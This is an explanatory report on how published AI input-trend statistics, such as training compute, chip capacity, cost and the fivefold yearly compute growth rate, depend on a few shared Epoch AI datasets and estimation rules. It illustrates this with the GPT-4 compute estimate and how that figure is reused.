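# How AI input-trend indicators depend on a few shared datasets and compute-estimation rules

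## What the indicators measure and who supplies the data

Input-trend indicators are published statistics on the resources used in artificial intelligence (AI), such as the computation developers use to train a model, the chips they buy and the electricity those chips draw. They differ from measures of capability, such as test scores, which describe what a finished model can do. Legislators use the indicators to decide which models a law should cover, energy agencies to plan for demand, and forecasters to estimate how fast AI will advance. Most of the widely quoted figures come from a few databases at Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute that began work in 2021. A mistake in one of those databases can therefore affect several indicators at once, and figures that seem to confirm one another independently may agree because they share a source.

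### Compute and its units

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, a compact format that is faster but less precise. At that speed, one H100 running continuously would need almost 13 years to perform 8×10^23 operations, roughly the number Meta used to train its 2023 language model Llama 2 70B.

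Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to train a model. Inference compute is the FLOP used to run the model afterwards, including the long reasoning some models do before answering. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference every time somebody uses it.

Because these quantities span such a wide range, analysts often count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^25 FLOP is 100 times 10^23 FLOP, or two orders of magnitude more. Growth rates can be given as a yearly growth factor, orders of magnitude per year, or a doubling time, and each can be converted into the others. A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year gains log₁₀(g) orders of magnitude a year and doubles every 12 × log(2)/log(g) months. For g = 5, that is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and a doubling time of 5.2 months.

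### Six indicators and their uses

Training compute is the indicator with the most direct legal use. Epoch AI notes that some rules, such as those in the EU AI Act, apply above a training-compute threshold. Regulators then have to estimate how many models will exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) argues that if they underestimate the number, they may build too little capacity to enforce their rules.

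Chip capacity is the total computing power of the AI chips in the world, or of those held by one company. It limits how much research, training and inference can happen at once. Analysts usually express it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same rated speed. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, and forecasters need it to estimate how much compute a future budget will buy.

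Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new training method needs 10^23 FLOP to reach a score that used to take 10^24, efficiency has risen tenfold. Researchers can't measure efficiency directly, so they infer it from the compute and test scores of many models. Forecasters use the result to separate progress in software from progress through scale.

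Epoch AI calculates training cost by spreading the purchase price of the chips over their working life, assigning the training run its share and adding the cost of energy. The result gives an idea of who can afford to build the largest models, though it leaves out salaries. Energy indicators mostly describe power capacity, in watts, for a training run or a whole site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* compares one gigawatt to the power needed for around a million US homes. Epoch AI also reports that data centers draw on average only 60 to 80% of their capacity, so capacity overstates consumption.

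The November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard lists yearly growth factors for four of these series. The training-cost conversions follow from the formula above.

| Series | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.7 |
| Training cost | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 0.54 |
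| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

### The databases and what they rest on

Epoch AI maintains more than a dozen databases. Seven supply most of the input trends: *AI Models*, *Machine Learning Hardware*, *AI Chip Sales*, *AI Chip Owners*, *AI Chip Users*, *AI Data Centers* and *AI Companies*. Each has some raw evidence of its own, and most also include figures from the others.

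| Database | Raw evidence | What it takes from the others |
|---|---|---|
| AI Models | Papers, technical reports, press releases, news | Chip specifications from Machine Learning Hardware |
| Machine Learning Hardware | Manufacturers' datasheets; catalogs and news for prices | The list of chips to cover, largely from AI Models |
| AI Chip Sales | Earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates, news | Little |
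| AI Chip Owners | Vendors' disclosures, analysts' estimates, news of large purchases | Total sales from AI Chip Sales |
| AI Data Centers | Satellite images, permits, company statements | Chip efficiency from Machine Learning Hardware; likely chip types from AI Chip Owners |
| AI Chip Users | Disclosed power capacity, reported cloud spending | Mix of chips from AI Chip Sales; server power from AI Data Centers |
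| AI Companies | Company disclosures, executives' statements, news | Little |

*AI Models* is the oldest and most used of the datasets, covering more than 3,700 models going back to 1950. When a developer publishes a model's training compute, staff copy the figure; otherwise they estimate it. They also label each record by its uncertainty. With 90% confidence, the compute figure should be within a factor of 3 of the true value in a "Confident" record, a factor of 10 in a "Likely" one and a factor of about 30 in a "Speculative" one. According to Epoch AI's field guide, only 1,429 of 3,731 models have a compute figure, 225 have a cost, and 63 have a value for the most useful measure of utilization, which is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieved.

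Epoch AI calculates some columns from other data. For example, it calculates a training run's power draw by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's rated power, then by one factor for the rest of the server and another for cooling and other losses in the building. If staff misidentify the chip, the power figure will be wrong, and the cost figure probably will be too. The compute estimate will also be wrong if it was based on the hardware.

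Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but does not regularly publish how many chips of each type it sold. Epoch AI therefore estimates chip numbers by splitting the revenue among chip types, using the company's remarks to investors, and dividing each part by an estimated price. For 2025, it assumes a price of $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or the closely related H200. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a good outside check when he disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its total is very close, but its Blackwell figure is about 15% low.

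*AI Chip Owners* divides the sales total among companies. When nobody has disclosed which chips a data center uses, Epoch AI measures its cooling equipment on satellite images, estimates how much power that equipment could support, and assumes that the site holds whatever chips its owner had recently been buying. Where another value was available for comparison, the cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of it. That is encouraging, although staff had tuned the model on the reference data. Epoch AI also uses the sales total to judge how complete its data-center list is, and estimates that the list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 2026, with a range from 30% to 79%. If the sales total is too high, the list covers a larger share than estimated.

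*AI Chip Users* has less in common with the other indicators. It estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on the company's own statement of its power capacity, an estimated 1.9 gigawatts. Staff also made a second estimate from reported spending on cloud computing and the hourly price of chips, which gave 1.64 million. The two methods start from largely different data, so their agreement is some evidence for the result. They agree less closely for the end of 2024, when they give 384,000 and 506,000.

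### Why one institute supplies so much of it

Compiling the data takes a lot of tedious work. When Epoch AI launched its first dashboard of key numbers, it described the relevant data as scattered across many papers and hard to gather without expertise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* similarly described hardware data as "fragmented and incomplete". Staff now run an automated search for new models every week and add others by hand. The institute had 21 full-time employees and spent $5 million in 2025, according to its impact report (Epoch AI (2026)), though not all of that went on databases. Few universities or ministries would pay to repeat this work when they can download the result.

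Anyone can download Epoch AI's data, and the license allows copying and reuse with credit. The file is updated daily, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025). The research firm SemiAnalysis has a data-center model that also relies on satellite images, but it sells the model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Civil servants and graduate students will therefore usually use Epoch AI's free data.

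Common definitions are a less obvious benefit of shared datasets. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined step, which some papers count as one operation and others as two. Figures combined from both kinds of paper could be off by a factor of two. Epoch AI always counts two. Written notes for 1,690 of the models also let readers redo the estimates. The notes for Llama 2 70B give two estimates of its training compute, one based on the hours of chip time and the other on the size of the model and its data, and they differ by less than 10%.

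These advantages have earned Epoch AI trust. Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving calls its reports "a frequent source of parameter value estimates" for the organization's work on AI timelines. Stanford University's yearly AI Index also uses Epoch AI's data, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) credits Epoch AI for its chart of notable models. When Epoch AI opened its data hub, it said that its own research on training compute and development costs draws on the data as well.

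The definitions still differ in places. The main page of Epoch AI's models database defines a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute at its release, whereas the field guide's definition covers only the five largest. The same main page counts a model as highly cited, and therefore notable, if it has more than 1,000 citations, but Epoch AI's inclusion rules require more than 5,000. Anyone comparing two counts of notable or frontier models should check which rule each one uses.

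### Shared errors

A shared error is one mistake, assumption or gap that affects several indicators because they use the same source or rule. Similarly, if a factory calibrates five thermometers against one reference instrument that reads two degrees too high, all five will read two degrees too high. Their readings will agree, but averaging them will not remove the error, and only an instrument with a different calibration could reveal it.

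In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, each company's uncertainty range reflects uncertainty about both its share and the total number of Nvidia chips. An error in the total affects every company's estimate. If the total is 10% too high, all the companies' Nvidia holdings are overestimated, but their ranking doesn't change. In the documentation, Epoch AI staff warn readers to keep this in mind when two companies' ranges overlap.

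Some figures in the growth table above also depend on each other in a less obvious way. Training compute grows 5× a year and training cost 3.5×, so the compute that a dollar buys should grow by 5/3.5, or about 1.43× a year. The separate series for chip performance per dollar shows 1.49×, though the periods differ. A good part of this match comes from the arithmetic, because the cost estimates start from chip prices, so it is weaker confirmation than independent data would give.

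The simplest kind of shared error multiplies every estimate by the same factor, which makes the levels wrong but leaves growth rates unchanged. For example, if every estimate assumes a utilization rate twice the true one, every training-compute figure is double what it should be. A growth rate is one year's figure divided by the previous year's, so the doubling cancels out.

An error that grows over time distorts both the growth rate and the level. If true growth is 5× a year and the overcount rises by 10% a year, the published rate will be 5.5×, and after six years the level will be 77% too high. A constant can cause this kind of error when the conditions it was based on change. The power formula in *AI Models* multiplies chip power by 1.82, a value from an H100 server, for every run on more than one chip. The data-center database uses a factor of 1.74, from Nvidia's newer GB200 system,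 for much the same purpose. As developers move to newer chips, the two power series may diverge, though by less than 5% on these numbers.

Missing entries mainly affect counts, so a database that lacks a third of the models above some threshold will undercount them by a third. Missing entries can also distort a growth rate if the share left out grows or if the omitted models are larger than the recorded ones.

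The last kind of problem is a definition that no longer fits. A figure can be calculated correctly from accurate records and still not measure what readers want to know. Epoch AI encountered this problem in November 2026, when it introduced an index of inference capacity that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as rated speed. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year by that index, while computing capacity by the older measure grew 2.6×.

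## GPT-4's training compute: how one estimate is made and reused

OpenAI did not publish the training compute of GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1×10^25 FLOP. Its researchers have since used that figure to estimate the compute of other models and to describe the size of data centers and future training runs. When a developer publishes no figure, Epoch usually estimates compute either from the chips used and how long they ran, or from the size of the model and its training data. When it has too little information for either method, it sometimes infers compute from test scores.

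### Estimating from hardware

The hardware method, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes it, multiplies four numbers:

Training compute = chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Developers often publish the number of chips and the training time as one combined figure, such as chip-days. The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's datasheet and depends on the number format, such as 8-bit or 16-bit. Utilization accounts for the time chips spend waiting for memory or for one another. Epoch AI considers utilization of 30 to 50% typical of large training runs. If the developer hasn't published its utilization, Epoch AI's staff choose a value based on similar models from the same period.

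ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI presented in 2020, is Epoch AI's worked example. OpenAI wrote that it had trained the largest version for roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being an Nvidia chip. It did not mention the number format, so staff assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP/s. They also assumed a utilization of 0.3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is:

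2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25×10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1×10^21 FLOP

With a utilization of 0.5 it would be 1.35×10^22.

Other evidence mostly supports the assumed range. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) cites a utilization of 48% for BLOOM, an open language model trained on Nvidia A100 chips. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) reports that AI companies training trillion-parameter models on H100s reached up to 40% with 16-bit numbers and 35% with 8-bit numbers. According to SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall*, A100s could not exceed about 60% when training large language models, even with all the optimizations of 2022.

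Utilization can change quickly, though, even on the same chip. According to a summary of SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025), better software alone raised 16-bit utilization on H100s from 34% to 54% during 2024, for a model the size of GPT-3. A compute estimate that assumed 40% all year would have been 18% too high in January and 26% too low in December, understating growth over the year by a factor of 1.6. This bias probably doesn't accumulate over many years, because developers keep moving to new chips with immature software.

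The same assumption can affect cost estimates in the opposite direction. Cottier and colleagues sometimes calculate chip-hours by dividing a model's training compute by the speed the chips achieved. If the compute figure came from counting operations, assuming too high a utilization makes the chip-hours and the cost too low. If it came from the hardware method with the same utilization, the two errors cancel.

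For models whose developers disclose very little, the number of chips and the training time are often less certain than utilization. To estimate the cost of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and a training run of 90 to 165 days. With 16-bit numbers and a utilization of 0.3 to 0.5, the lowest values together give 9.2×10^25 FLOP and the highest give 7.1×10^26, nearly eight times as much. On its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI gave an estimate below this range, 6.4×10^25 FLOP, which it inferred from test scores.

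### Counting operations

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and most of them are the strengths of connections between the units of a network. When the model processes a token, which is a word or part of a word, each connection requires one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. This is the forward pass. In training, the computer then works backward through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this backward pass costs about twice as much, or 4 FLOP per connection. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter and token:

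Training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer goes through the data more than once, each repetition counts again. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore:

6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13 = 3.8×10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI prefers the counting method when it has enough information, because that method requires no guess about utilization. Comparing estimates from the two methods can also reveal errors. If real utilization were lower than staff assume, the hardware estimates would all be too high, but the counted ones would not change.

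### Conventions that affect the result

Epoch AI counts a combined multiplication and addition as two FLOP, as chip manufacturers do in their ratings, so estimates made by counting operations are comparable with estimates made from hardware. Its staff do not weight operations by number format, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. Patel and Nishball calculate that 100,000 H100s have a peak of 99 billion billion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 198 billion billion with 8-bit numbers. At the utilizations they report, 40% for 16-bit and 35% for 8-bit, the cluster would perform 1.75 times as many operations in the same time with 8-bit numbers. Some growth in recorded compute can therefore come from less precise arithmetic instead of more hardware. A wrong guess about the format also distorts an estimate made from hardware, but doesn't affect one made by counting operations.

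Mixture-of-experts models have many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Epoch AI counts only the parameters in the active experts. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, staff enter 100 billion in the formula, and using the full trillion would overstate its compute tenfold. The total number of parameters is therefore not enough to estimate compute. Patel and Nishball put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, and *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) reports that it uses only some of them for each token.

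The recorded figure covers pretraining, including that of any existing model the developer built on. Staff record fine-tuning separately.

### An error in the worked example

Epoch AI's worked example for counting uses the larger version of the Transformer, the design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced and most language models still use. The example contains a small error. The model represents each token as 1,024 numbers, and each attention layer has 16 heads, which compare tokens with one another. Epoch AI assumes that each head takes 64 numbers as input, but in the original paper each head takes all 1,024 and reduces them to 64.

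| Step | Epoch AI's example | With 1,024 inputs per head |
|---|---|---|
| One attention layer, FLOP per token | 2.6×10^6 | 8.5×10^6 |
| All attention and fully connected layers | 2.5×10^8 | 3.5×10^8 |
| Final layer | 6.1×10^7 | 6.1×10^7 |
| Whole forward pass | 3.1×10^8 | 4.2×10^8 |
| Training on 7.5 billion tokens, with backward passes | 7.0×10^18 | 9.3×10^18 |

The corrected total is 1.34 times the one in the example. Epoch AI checked its parameter count against the paper's, and the two seemed to match, at about 210 million and 213 million. This was partly luck, because two errors largely offset each other. The error in the example leaves out 53 million attention parameters, while Epoch AI also counts the model's vocabulary table three times, which adds 61 million too many. Vaswani and colleagues used one shared table for all three purposes. Correcting both errors and using the paper's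 vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens gives a parameter count of 214 million.

Vaswani and colleagues also estimated the compute themselves. They multiplied 3.5 days on eight Nvidia P100 chips by 9.5 trillion FLOP/s, about each chip's full rated speed, and got 2.3×10^19 FLOP. The corrected count would imply 41% utilization, and the original count 30%. Both are within the usual range, so a hardware check could not have exposed the error either.

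The mistake makes very little difference in practice. Even Epoch AI's most reliable records may be wrong by a factor of 3. Its general formula for attention layers is correct, so other estimates that use it don't inherit the mistake.

The example also shows that the simple rule of 6 FLOP per parameter and token leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which increase with the length of the text. For the Transformer, with an average of 20 tokens, these operations are about 1% of the work in an attention layer. With 2,048 tokens, they would equal all the other work in that layer, so the rule can noticeably underestimate the compute of models trained on long texts.

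### How staff assign confidence labels

| Label | Factor either way, at 90% confidence | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer published the figure, or staff had to assume only the utilization |
| Likely | 10 | Another important detail is ambiguous, such as the number format |
| Speculative | 31 | Staff had to estimate both the hardware and the training time |

A record stays in the top category if utilization is its only assumed value, because the possible error is small. If the true value is between 0.3 and 0.5, a guess of 0.4 is at most a third too high. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical model, is less certain. Its developers trained it on one V100 for a week but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits for matrix calculations. These details could change the estimate by a factor of 4.

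The labels have had these numerical definitions since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. Each record has only one label, based on the least certain of its training compute, parameter count and dataset size. A record with a reliable compute estimate can therefore have a low-confidence label because its dataset size is uncertain. Epoch AI marks Speculative models with a question mark on its graphs and warns that some of their numbers may come from leaked sources.

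A label describes the error in one record, so readers can't tell from it whether two records are likely to be wrong in the same direction, for instance because staff derived one from the other.

### Where the GPT-4 figure comes from

OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware or training compute, citing competition and safety, in a passage quoted on the reference page *GPT 4*. In July 2023, Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered information on GPT-4 "from many sources" and offered the details to paying subscribers of SemiAnalysis. A year later, Patel and Nishball put the training compute at about 2.15×10^25 FLOP, using around 20,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI says it based its own estimate on "secondhand reporting", which let staff roughly estimate the hardware and duration.

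The reports probably go back to the same information. *GPT-4 Tokens*, an online page of leaked details, also lists 2.15×10^25 FLOP and 90 to 100 days, but with around 25,000 A100s and a utilization of 32 to 36%. An A100's 16-bit peak is 312 trillion FLOP/s, so 20,000 of them would have needed a utilization of 40 to 44% to reach the same total. It would be strange for two independent accounts to differ by a quarter on the number of chips and still match on the total to three digits. Somebody may have started with the total and worked out the utilization from it.

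Epoch AI's own cost estimates fit the larger cluster better. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. They start with a 2020 price of $15,000 for an A100, then multiply by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for networking, which gives about $31,000 per chip. At that price, $800 million buys roughly 26,000 chips.

The type of chip is better supported than the number of chips or days. Cottier and colleagues cite OpenAI's technical report to show that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and they date the H100's release to September, so OpenAI can't have used H100s. If we accept the leaked ranges for the other inputs, 20,000 chips for 90 days at 30% utilization would give 1.5×10^25 FLOP, and 25,000 chips for 100 days at SemiAnalysis' ceiling of 60% would give 4.0×10^25. The true value would then be within a factor of two of Epoch AI's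 figure.

Epoch AI's official label is much more cautious. It uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative record, which means a 90% range from 6.8×10^23 to 6.5×10^26 FLOP. But its mid-2025 list rates the same figure "Low-precision", the middle of that list's three ratings. I think a factor of 31 in each direction is too wide for GPT-4, unless the leaks are badly wrong.

### Records and comparisons that depend on it

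It is therefore reasonable to test an error of a factor of two. If GPT-4's compute were half the estimate, some of the figures below would change by a factor of two, and one would not change at all.

| Figure | As published | If GPT-4 used 4.2×10^25 | If GPT-4 used 1.05×10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2.5, training FLOP | 1.0×10^25 | 1.7×10^25 | 1.0×10^25 |
| Claude 3 Opus, as a share of GPT-4 | 76% | 38% | 152% |
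| Falcon-180B, as a share of GPT-4 | 18% | 9% | 36% |
| GPT-4-size runs a month at Fairwater Atlanta | 23 | 11 or 12 | 46 |
| Possible training run in 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4 | 5,000 to 300,000 | 2,500 to 150,000 | 10,000 to 600,000 |

Inflection-2.5's compute estimate is the one that depends most directly on GPT-4's. In March 2024, the startup Inflection AI announced that the model had used 40% of GPT-4's training compute (*Inflection-2.5*, 2024), which is 8.4×10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Inflection had already reported 1.0×10^25 FLOP for its previous, weaker model, Inflection-2, so Epoch's staff assumed that the new model had used at least as much and recorded 1.0×10^25. The record would therefore stay the same if GPT-4's figure were halved.

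Inflection AI didn't explain how it knew GPT-4's compute. In *8th March 2024*, the blogger Willison (2024) remarked that he hadn't known the number was public. If the company had reliable private information, any error in Epoch AI's GPT-4 estimate carries over to the 8.4×10^24 estimate for Inflection's model. But if the company calculated the 40% from the leaked 2.15×10^25, its model used 8.6×10^24, and that figure would be right even if the leak was wrong. In that case, the company's statement couldn't be independent evidence about GPT-4.

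If the 40% figure and Epoch AI's minimum are both correct, GPT-4 used at least 2.5×10^25 FLOP, a fifth more than the estimate. This is only weak evidence, because improved methods may have let Inflection AI train the better model with less compute.

Epoch AI inferred from test scores that Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, was trained with 1.6×10^25 FLOP, and added that its compute was "known to be similar" to GPT-4's. A change in GPT-4's figure would not automatically change this estimate. But if the change left Claude 3 Opus at 38% of GPT-4's compute, the two would no longer look very similar, and Epoch AI's staff would have to reconsider either the test-score estimate or the claim of similarity.

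The estimates for two later Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, depend less on GPT-4's estimate. Epoch AI starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it puts at 1 to 4×10^25 FLOP, "similar to GPT-4", and assumes that Anthropic scaled up from there, to 5.0×10^25 for Sonnet 4 and 1.5×10^26 for Opus 4. If these estimates scaled fully with GPT-4's, doubling GPT-4's figure would raise them to 1.0×10^26 and 3.0×10^26. The increase would probably be smaller, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which limits its compute independently of GPT-4.

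Researchers also use GPT-4's training compute as a unit of measurement. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reported that Falcon-180B, then the largest downloadable model by training compute, was trained with about a fifth of GPT-4's compute. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 such runs a month. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that chip production would allow a training run of 10^29 to 5×10^30 FLOP by 2030, or 5,000 to 300,000 times GPT-4. An error in GPT-4's figure would affect only these comparisons. Falcon-180B's figure would still be 3.8×10^24 FLOP, and the 2030 forecast in FLOP would not change.

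The estimate of GPT-4's cost depends on some of the same second-hand information. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run cost $40 million. They extrapolate from this at the historical growth rate of 2.4× a year and conclude that the most expensive publicly announced model will cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. If GPT-4 had cost $80 million, the same calculation would reach $1 billion about nine and a half months earlier. The cost is calculated from chip-hours, so overestimating the number of chips or days would inflate both the compute and cost estimates. An error in the assumed utilization would change only the compute estimate.

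## The fivefold yearly growth rate and the reports that repeat it

The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is also one data point in the most widely quoted statistic on AI inputs, the growth rate of training compute. Epoch AI puts this rate at 5× a year for frontier language models. Other organizations repeat that figure or similar ones, sometimes as a doubling time of about five months. Its reliability depends on which models researchers include and how they derive one number from many uncertain estimates.

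### Fitting a line to training compute

Researchers fit the trend to the logarithm of training compute. If compute grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × year

They choose a and b to minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the models. The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude per year, about 0.7 for the current trend.

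Wrong records can tilt this line. If each record is off by e orders of magnitude, the slope changes by:

sum of (t − t̄) × e, divided by the sum of (t − t̄)²

Here t is a model's release date and t̄ is the average release date. If e is the same for every model, the numerator is zero and the slope doesn't change. An error in a single record changes the slope more the further that model is from the middle of the period. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, close to the middle of a trend that runs from 2020 to 2026. With 60 models spread evenly over those years, a tenfold error in GPT-4's record alone would change the growth rate by less than 1%.

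### The 2022 paper and the AlphaGo problem

Epoch AI's database and its growth rate both go back to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), in which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems and divided the history of training compute into three eras. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.6 months, or 4.4× a year. They also identified a separate group of very large models, starting in late 2015, whose compute doubled only every 9.9 months.

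The best-known earlier estimate, by Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI, was much faster. They found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, using 15 systems. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to September 2012 through December 2017, they got 3.7 months, so most of the disagreement came from the period covered, not the records used. Over five years, a 3.4-month doubling time means growth of about 200,000×, and a 5.6-month doubling time about 1,700×. Lohn and Musser (2022) used the faster rate to project training costs and concluded that the growth was unsustainable.

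The two estimates are also less independent than they look, because Sevilla and colleagues used the estimation techniques from Amodei and Hernandez's appendix when a paper did not report its compute.

The choice of models also had a large effect. Sevilla and colleagues first decided by eye which systems belonged to the large-scale group, then set a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. They disclosed this and found that other thresholds made little difference.

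Two systems caused particular trouble. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go, used far more compute than other models of 2017, mostly to simulate games. Sevilla and colleagues ran a separate fit on models that had set a new record for compute between 2016 and 2022:

| Record-setting models, 2016–2022 | Doubling time | Growth per year | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
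| With both AlphaGo systems | 8.5 months | 2.7× | 0.66 |
| Without them | 7.5 months | 3.0× | 0.93 |

R² is the share of the variation in log compute that the line accounts for. Without the two systems, the line fits much better and is steeper, because they had raised its early end. Removing them also increased the number of models in the fit from seven to nine, since later models no longer had to beat AlphaGo Zero to set a record. The size of the effect is unclear because, with the AlphaGo systems included, the paper gives a doubling time of one year in the text but 8.5 months in the table.

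### From 4.4× to the current figure

By May 2024, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. It had also adopted a simpler definition of the frontier. Researchers go through the models in order of release and keep each one that was among the ten largest so far. The results depended heavily on which models they kept and where they started:

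| Models in the fit | Period, to May 2024 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Ten largest at release | from 2010 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Large-scale models by the 2022 definition | from 2010 | 3.7× | 6.4 months |
| Ten largest, without the AlphaGo systems | from about 2018 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | from about 2018 | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
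| All notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |

The growth rate from 2010 to 2024 is 5.3× with or without the AlphaGo systems, because they came out in 2017, in the middle of the period, where a model has little influence on the slope. They fall at the very start of the period used to estimate growth since 2018, and including them lowers that estimate from 4.2× to 3.3×.

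Language models grew much faster at first because they started small and were still catching up with other kinds of AI. Growth among the largest language models slowed around 2020, when they reached the overall frontier. Epoch AI therefore reasonably starts its current trend in that year, so the fivefold rate describes only the period after the catch-up.

Epoch AI recommended 4 to 5× a year as a summary, partly because analyses of notable models, frontier models, language models and the largest models of individual companies gave similar rates. This agreement is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one way of choosing models, but much weaker evidence that the records are right, because the same models appear in several of the analyses. GPT-4, for instance, belongs in all four.

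Epoch AI also tested the rate by projecting forward from GPT-3's 3×10^23 FLOP in May 2020. At 4× a year, the largest model of March 2023 would have used about 1×10^25 FLOP, and at 5× a year, 3×10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2×10^25, is between the two. But GPT-4 was already in the data behind the trend, so the test couldn't have revealed an error in GPT-4's compute estimate.

The November 2026 dashboard bases its trend on the top five models instead of the top ten. According to Epoch AI's changelog, staff clarified the criterion for frontier models in May 2025, but the entry gives no details. The cutoff has little effect on the estimated growth rate. In the 2024 analysis, every cutoff from the top five to the top 20 gave a rate between 5.15× and 5.44× a year.

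Other choices change the estimate more. In a comparison of Chinese and non-Chinese models with data from January 2025, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.8× a year outside China, based on 60 models. Allowing the trend to bend after fewer data points lowered this to 4.4×, and using only the largest model at each point in time gave 4.2×. The researchers used test scores to estimate 11 missing compute figures, including those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that this made no noticeable difference.

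For the current rate of 5×, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Compounded over five years, that range becomes about 1,000× to 7,800×. The trend may also not extend to the present. The dashboard gives total growth since 2020 as roughly 10,000×, which at 5× a year would take 5.7 years, from early 2020 to late 2025. Epoch AI's summary page, which links to survey data from July 2026, still lists xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Developers have released newer models without publishing their compute.

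### Which models count as notable

For the trend among notable models, the rules for admitting a model matter too. Under Epoch AI's inclusion rules, a model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its paper has more than 5,000 citations
- its training compute cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- it has more than a million monthly users
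- it was the best model at a task of genuine interest
- it has comparable historical significance, or staff judge it equally notable for another reason

The lower threshold of 1,000 citations on the main page of Epoch AI's database is probably the older rule, because the 2022 paper and the *Epoch Database Guide* also use it, though the changelog doesn't mention an increase.

A higher citation threshold mainly removes older models. A paper needs years to collect thousands of citations, so recent models usually qualify in other ways, such as cost or number of users. If the removed models are mostly small academic ones, average compute in the early years rises and the trend becomes flatter. Suppose the change doubles the average in the first year and its effect fades steadily to nothing by the last. A yearly growth rate of 4.1× would then fall to 3.9× over 14 years, or to 3.7× over six.

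The cost rule has the opposite effect. It includes models because they used a lot of compute, and few early models cost a million dollars, so most of the large models it adds are recent. However, Sevilla and colleagues expected their own preference for large, recent models to slow the measured growth, because the largest models in their data had grown more slowly than the rest. The net effect of the rules is therefore hard to predict without repeating the fit.

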